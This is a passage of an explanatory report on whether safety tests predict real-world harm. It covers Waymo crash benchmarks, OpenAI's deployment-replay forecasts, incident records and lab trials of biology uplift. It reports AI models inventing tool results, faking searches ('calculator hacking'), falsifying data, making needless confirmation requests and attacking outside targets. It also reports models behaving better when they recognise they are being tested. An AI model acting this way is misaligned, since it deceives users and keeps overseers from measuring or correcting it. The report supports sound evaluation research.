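Front-to-rear crashes would make up about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes, but they make up nearly half of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found that the other vehicle usually hits the Waymo car in these crashes.

The IIHS study is the main independent check. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and the researchers read the crash narratives to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The driverless rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent due to chance in the count of 64. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, almost exactly Waymo's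 own figure.

The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 percent in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. The benchmark may also explain some of it, because Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

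Deaths are still too rare to judge these cars by. At the national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the threshold set by the rule of three. Waymo says it has too few miles to test its death rate. It also excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven little on them, and none of its cities gets much snow. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so no crash rate can be calculated for them. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not say whether that was many or few.

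The crash record also pools years of software releases. Each new release drives slightly differently and has no crash record of its own, so Waymo still approves it using tests and simulations. The company treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

### What the human benchmark includes

Early comparisons of automated and conventional cars were badly misleading because they counted different crashes for each. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) found one crash per 42,017 miles for automated test cars and about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. Much of what lies behind this 12-fold difference may be reporting, since companies had to report damage of any amount, while people report perhaps half of their crashes. In 60 percent of the test-car crashes, the relative speed was under 10 miles per hour, and the most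 common kind was a conventional car hitting the test car from behind.

Waymo now assumes in its injury benchmark that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the police-reported figure to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82, so Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

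Empty cars are a subtler problem. About half of driverless crashes happen with nobody in the automated vehicle, which leaves fewer people who could be hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 percent of comparable human ones, and that empty vehicles explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good support for the overall result, but injury figures alone still make a fleet that often drives empty look safer than it is.

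Other critics accept the numbers but object to using the average human driver as the standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than human drivers "an unlivable standard". The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock, however, put the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol at 41 percent, which allows a rough bound. Removing that share of the 58 expected serious crashes, with miles unchanged, would leave 34, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 91 percent fewer. There is some direct evidence for newer cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent models driven by people, and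 92 percent fewer than for all cars.

### Whether the early proxies would have predicted this

No published study seems to have scored several automated fleets on a proxy before deployment and then compared the scores with their later crash rates. Most of the existing evidence comes from one company.

The raw crash rate of 2014 to 2017 pointed in the wrong direction. Disengagements did become rarer, with Waymo's miles per disengagement rising from 5,600 to 11,000 in a year, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). But nobody had a ratio for converting disengagements into expected crashes, and without Cruise's mileage IIHS could not test whether Waymo and Cruise, whose disengagement figures were nearly equal in 2019, went on to have similar crash rates. Waymo's simulated handovers were a better guide, suggesting in 2020 that its cars would rarely run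 into the vehicle ahead, which the IIHS study later confirmed on driverless trips. The Chandler reconstructions were also right about the direction, but their 82 percent isn't comparable with the 82 percent fall in injury crashes, because the first is a share of simulated fatal crashes and the second is a fall in the rate per mile.

Less severe crashes were the best early guide to serious ones. Jang cites a comparison after 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported ones. With 38 times the mileage, the reduction in injury crashes is 82 percent. The early figures also correctly pointed to a fall in serious crashes but understated its size, because the reduction has been larger for worse crashes: 68 percent for police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, about 82 percent for injuries and 95 percent for serious injuries. Another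 company's software might have the opposite pattern, with few minor crashes but an occasional catastrophic one, and judging it by its minor crashes would then make it look safer than it was.

California's new reports could allow a proper test because they will include each company's hard braking, collisions and miles driven. But the companies will know that the regulator is counting how often their cars brake hard, and they can program the cars to do it less.

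## Whether tests of language models predict behaviour in use

Waymo's cars eventually produced a crash record that could be compared with the early proxies. Similarly, a company that tests a language model before release can later check its logs to see how often the model misbehaves in use. But the logs seldom show whether anyone was harmed, so most of the evidence on whether these tests work is about the model's behaviour rather than the harm it causes.

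### Forecasting the worst query

A test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. If one query in a million produces dangerous advice, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a billion queries will produce it about 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests using extreme value theory, which road researchers use to estimate crashes from near misses.

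Jones and colleagues first needed an equivalent of the near miss. An answer either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so a test with no bad answers leaves nothing to extrapolate from. But a model's output is partly random, so a query that it refuses 999 times may get a bad answer on the next attempt. They therefore give each query an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate this by sending the same query many times and counting the bad answers. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

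The largest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise with the size of the sample, because a bigger sample includes more unusual queries. The rise was regular enough to extend:

−log(largest probability among n queries) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here C and k are constants for a given model and behaviour. To estimate them, the researchers take the ten queries with the highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), so that the curve becomes a straight line when plotted against log n. They then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

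Suppose the largest probability of a bad answer to any one query is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The base-10 logarithms are −6 and −4, so ten times as many queries moved the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the logarithm will be −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. For a million queries, the forecast probability is about one in 15. Nobody would have seen a bad answer in the test, but a person who sent the worst of a million queries repeatedly would get a bad answer about once in every 15 tries.

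Small errors in the test lead to larger errors in the forecast. If the largest probability among the 1,000 queries had been one in 20,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 160 instead of one in 60.

The straight line assumes that the tail's shape parameter is zero, so the researchers don't have to estimate it. Errors in that parameter ruined several of the Indiana crash estimates. If the assumption is wrong, the forecast will get worse the further they extend it. Their task is also easier than Indiana's because a query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 produces the bad answer about once in 1,000 attempts, while road researchers have to assume that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses.

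The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen probability and the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

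### How close the forecasts came

In the main experiment, the researchers had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured the queries' elicitation probabilities in four of Anthropic's models. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and checked them against much larger samples. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries in the test, instead of only the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities.

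Jones and colleagues give the average errors as logarithms. The table shows them converted into the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from a test of 1,000 queries | about 20 | about 330 |

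Extrapolating from the tail was clearly better than fitting a curve to everything. But its average error, a factor of 50, is still large, and it combines good forecasts with very bad ones. The tail method came within a factor of ten of the true largest probability 72 percent of the time. If the 72 percent figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts. Of the forecasts for 90,000 queries based on tests of 900, 86 percent came within a factor of ten.

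Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The typical forecast of the largest probability was off by a factor of only 1.5, and 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether that probability would exceed one half. A key word is still a proxy for useful instructions, since an answer can contain the word and be wrong.

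Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They gave a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of background instructions. Where none of the tested instructions made the unwanted choice more likely than not, their forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal curve. They acknowledge that a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

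The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go far beyond the range that was checked. The larger samples also came from the same source as the small ones. This is like predicting a year's conflicts at an intersection from one day's and checking the prediction against the conflicts recorded that year. The check shows that the extrapolation works when the queries are of the same kind, but not whether it still works when users learn from each other which queries succeed. Nobody checked the forecasts against harm.

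### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem of unrealistic queries by using real conversations. It introduced the idea in December 2025 as "production evaluations", and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller test.

Researchers take a random conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of replies with each label is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, which gives the observed rate.

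The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before its release. After improving their software, they revised the forecasts, which was after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

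| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
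| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was most accurate for false statements about tools, which tripled. It was within 5 percent of the new rate. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

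In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across all releases was off by a factor of 1.5, and forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are much more common than others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks beside most of the road results.

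A fairer comparison is with the simplest forecast, that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that their method would beat this forecast, but the test did not support this (p = 0.66). In their published rates for GPT-5.4, the observed rates correlate at about 0.88 with the rates from replayed conversations and at about 0.87 with the old model's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. In Kansas City, past crashes were likewise at least as good a guide as conflicts.

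Replaying predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group as the one where accuracy matters most. But choosing behaviours because their rates changed favours almost any method over one that predicts no change, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

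The method's predictions of the direction of change are a better argument for it, because the old rates can't predict direction. OpenAI's established tests use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. For disallowed content over three releases, these tests predicted the right direction in 16 of 27 cases and replaying did so in 20. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests were right in 7 and replaying in 12.

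To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any difference from the observed rates had to come from the replay. Most of the largest errors did, partly because the replay software differed from the software that serves real users. With a perfect replica, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The traffic simulators had a similar problem, since their conflict counts depended on the program as well as the road. OpenAI has a better chance of fixing it because it can run the real model.

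However, repairs to the replay software make it harder to build up a record of checked forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, gives new forecasts, including 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000, but says that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the software had changed too much. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only one of these releases with published forecasts that the team fixed before seeing the outcome and then checked.

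The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Extrapolating from the tail could help here. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for that selection.

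### When a model can tell it is being tested

Replaying real conversations is also meant to reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell may behave differently, and OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 1 percent of test runs. One never recognises a test, so it also misbehaves in about 1 percent of real tasks. The other recognises half of the test runs and behaves perfectly in those, so it must misbehave in 2 percent of the rest, which will be roughly its rate in use. If it recognised 99 percent of test runs, its misbehaviour rate in tests would fall to 0.02 percent with no change in its behaviour towards users.

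Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The model mentioned being tested less often when it wasn't asked. Its written reasoning did so in 27 percent of runs in a set of tests for scheming, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones.

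Agents' work is harder to replay than chats because agents run commands and change files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which another model imitated the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these replays, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work, which came from several models, was 0.76 percent. The coding replays were apparently less convincing than the chat replays, or Astra was better at noticing that it was being tested.

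Serious misbehaviour flags fell by 53 percent, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. The fall is 57 percent when tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test are left out. That is reassuring, but this exclusion misses cases where a model recognised the test without writing so. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

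| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Unintended outcomes in staged office work, without rules on asking the user first | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same, with those rules | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The reduction is smallest in the test that most resembles ordinary use. The tests measure different behaviours, so evaluation awareness may not explain the difference. But a developer who used the first row as a forecast would expect far too large a reduction. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether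 the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra's reasoning in those challenges often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and a model that attacks only fake targets would be less dangerous than its score suggests. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

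### A ranking of models by cheating

The same questions apply to public rankings, but there is less information to answer them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

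Anyone choosing between models needs a test with relative validity, meaning that models with lower scores also cheat less in use. The highest- and lowest-scoring models would keep their order unless the ratio of cheating in use to cheating in the test was more than 78 times as high for the lowest-scoring model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon would swap places if the ratio was twice as high for the lower-scoring of the two, and a modest difference in evaluation awareness could produce that.

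To test the ranking, someone would have to draw a random sample of real tasks, run each model on all of them, and count the cheating by one fixed standard. The tasks must be the same because customers may give one model harder work than another, and hard or impossible tasks are more likely to lead to cheating. Gray Swan would need to finalise its scores beforehand. If five models then came out in exactly the predicted order, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a random ordering would match only once in 120 times. The ranking should also predict cheating better than a simpler method, such as ordering the models by general ability.

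The obstacle is that each developer holds the logs for its own models. Williams and colleagues tried to get partly around this by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less 64 percent of the time; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. WildChat consists of chats, so it offers little help with agents that carry out long tasks.

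### What incident records leave out

Even a perfect forecast of misbehaviour would leave open how often it hurts someone. The nearest equivalent to police crash records is a handful of public databases compiled largely from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that their counts mix three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

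Surveys give a rough estimate of the share of road crashes that go unreported, and traffic counts measure exposure. For most AI harms neither figure is public. The European Union requires developers to report some serious incidents to regulators but doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic risks from a few large developers, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

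Suppose people use a system 100 million times in one year and 300 million times in the next, while harm per use falls from 10 to 5 cases per million. Total harm rises from 1,000 cases to 1,500, although each use is half as dangerous. If growing press interest also raises the share of cases recorded from 1 to 4 percent, the number of incidents in the database rises from 10 to 60. A reader who saw this sixfold rise might conclude that the system had become much more dangerous.

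Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure and harm per use separately and classify each problem by the two trends. A problem is "escalating" if both are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per use is falling, as in the example. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If the direction of either trend is unclear from the evidence, they don't classify the problem.

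The label "mitigating" is a little too reassuring. They say it suggests that safeguards are working, but harm per use would also fall if a system spread from vulnerable users to people at little risk, even if no one became safer. The label also doesn't show whether total harm is rising or falling.

Their example of chatbots and self-harm shows how weak the records are. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The database had two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries described individual people, so nearly all of that total comes from the other six. Three of those were composite accounts, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and three were reports of safety tests.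 Anyone who used this database to check a safety test would therefore be comparing it partly with other safety tests.

### Harms that depend on more than the model

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance or a poor fit with the setting, and less often alongside defects in the model. Three of their cases show why testing the model may not help.

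In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so checking how the app affected its users would not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This ordinary error became serious because no person checked the alert before the police acted. A test of the detector could measure how often it raises false alarms, but not how the school would respond to them.

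In the remaining case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues note that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. OpenAI's replays would be poorly suited to detecting this because the grader labels one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but they were also forecasting rates per reply.

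The 1,331 incidents can't show what share of all harm comes from outside the model, because journalists can see that a school had no procedure more easily than they can see a defect in a model, and two coders often disagreed about which failure was to blame. Still, the cases are real, and existing measures mostly assess the model or its output. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics in *Measuring What Matters*, from research published largely before late 2023. Of these, 57 percent assessed the model and 43 percent its output, with some counted under both, while 25 percent assessed how people interacted with that output. Few papers explained how a measure related to harm that users experienced, or what score should lead a developer to change the system.

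## Biology question tests and trials with people at the bench

Researchers have done more in biology than in any other area of AI testing to check how a score relates to harm. Developers worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and they judge that risk partly by how well the model answers biology questions. In 2025 researchers compared this proxy with a measure closer to the harm. They recorded what novices managed to do in a laboratory over eight weeks, half of them with language models and half without.

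### From a right answer to an attack

For a model's knowledge to lead to an attack, the model must know what specialists know. A novice must get that knowledge from it and recognise bad advice. The novice must then do the work with real cells and equipment. Someone who wants to cause harm must also obtain the materials, complete the whole project undetected and release the result.

Written tests measure only the model's knowledge. Trials at a computer also measure how well novices use the model, and laboratory trials add the physical work. No test measures the step from laboratory skill to an attack, and there is no useful incident record to compare the results with.

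Researchers call the help a person gets from a model uplift, and often express it as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

The ratio depends on how hard the task is. If half of all novices succeed unaided, even a perfect model can only double the success rate.

### What models score on the written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out laboratory methods and fix failed experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on test questions from their own specialties. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it employs one of the laboratory trial's senior authors.

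The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models. Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only questions of the virology test, tied for third place with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the experts scored 21.1 percent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar questions about organisms that infect people, the 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent and the experts scored 31 percent. The top five models were within one percentage point of each other.

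METR points out that when models scored below experts on these tests, developers could use the result to help rule out a serious risk. Now all 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test, so a score above the experts' is little help in telling which models are dangerous.

Tests of complete plans are harder. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks models to plan molecular cloning, the routine lab work of assembling and copying pieces of DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall. It failed 14 of the 50 tasks that asked for a full protocol, even with ten attempts at each. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. More often it skipped a check that an experienced biologist would normally make, so an expert still needs to review its plans.

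Written questions can also use cleaner data than scientists see in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists see every day. OpenAI's own test has 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data.

### Novices at a computer

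Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risk, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had scores for four of the sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

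The absolute scores were still low, at about 5 percent without a model and 17 percent with one, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. The post adds that the one task that directly tested dual-use abilities (those with both civilian and military uses) had the noisiest results.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice will get from it, even when the task involves no laboratory work.

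### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial with real laboratory work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions turned off.

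The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, molecular cloning, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Slightly fewer people completed all three with language models than without. The table gives this result and the ones where the models seemed to help most. The intervals for cell culture are approximate and were calculated from the counts.

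| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

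The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when everyone was included. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps. For all but the final step of cloning, more people with models than without had completed the step.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, but did provide a modest benefit. They think an average uplift above 2.6 for a single task is unlikely. They designed the analysis behind that figure after seeing how few people had finished, so the figure deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

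Completing the core tasks is also far from making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and the cloning was simpler than usual.

### Why high scores brought so little help

One explanation is chance, because the trial was too small for such hard tasks. Its planners had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. If the true rate in the internet group was about 6.6 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 80 percent probability would take roughly 250 to 300 people in each group. The main result can't rule out that models doubled or halved the completion rate.

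Another explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests they needed to see how things were done. But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group completed it, and models helped most clearly on this task. Cloning includes a good deal of desk work that a model might be expected to do well, yet fewer people completed it with models than without.

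SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops biology tests for AI, and RAND later looked for the reason in participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined an early step of the cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them. This step needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as choosing correctly because their orders included the right pieces. The notebooks showed that many of these people then used the wrong pieces.

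| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had therefore made a mistake that manual skill could not fix. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right combination may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the 31 would have failed later anyway.

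The chats also showed that the models often gave wrong advice. This weakens the idea that inexperience will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become, though hands-on skill matters too, since 17 people chose correctly and still failed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

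Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Zhang's finding that models did better without the novices also suggests this. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. A standard increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the odds could also have been lower with more use.

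A measurement of what novices can do with a model should include clumsy use, because real novices would be clumsy too. The trial could still underestimate a determined person, who would not be limited to four hours a day and could practise at home. METR adds that other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial held soon after release would miss those tools.

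The models have also improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that older models handled badly written questions much worse. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift in cloning, though it doesn't show how much more. The low scores on *BenchBench-Cloning* suggest that current models would still make other mistakes, and a novice would have trouble noticing them. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best measurement of uplift at the bench is for models more than a year old.

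Repeating the trial would also help test the proxy. Participants in the 2025 trial could switch freely between models, so it gives one combined result for a group of high-scoring models. It can't show whether a model that scores higher on written tests helps novices more than one that scores lower. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, showing that would take many trials, and so far there has been only one sizeable trial.

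### Deciding before the evidence is in

Developers still use biology question tests as a proxy for harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology among the evaluations for a model meant for life-science research. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for two levels of biological danger, High and Critical. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

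OpenAI rates a model as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025 it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, and turned on the safeguards that go with the rating. It did so even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

Some newer tests don't yet have a cut-off. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know what result would indicate a worrying amount of help. A road engineer who has a conflict count but no crash-to-conflict ratio faces much the same problem.

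Part of the case for acting early is that laboratory trials are slow. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that took 18 days, from receiving access on October 26 to delivering the final report on November 13, four days before the launch. The assessment found no distinct step change in biological capability. Active Site's participants, by contrast, spent eight weeks in the laboratory, after long preparation by a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

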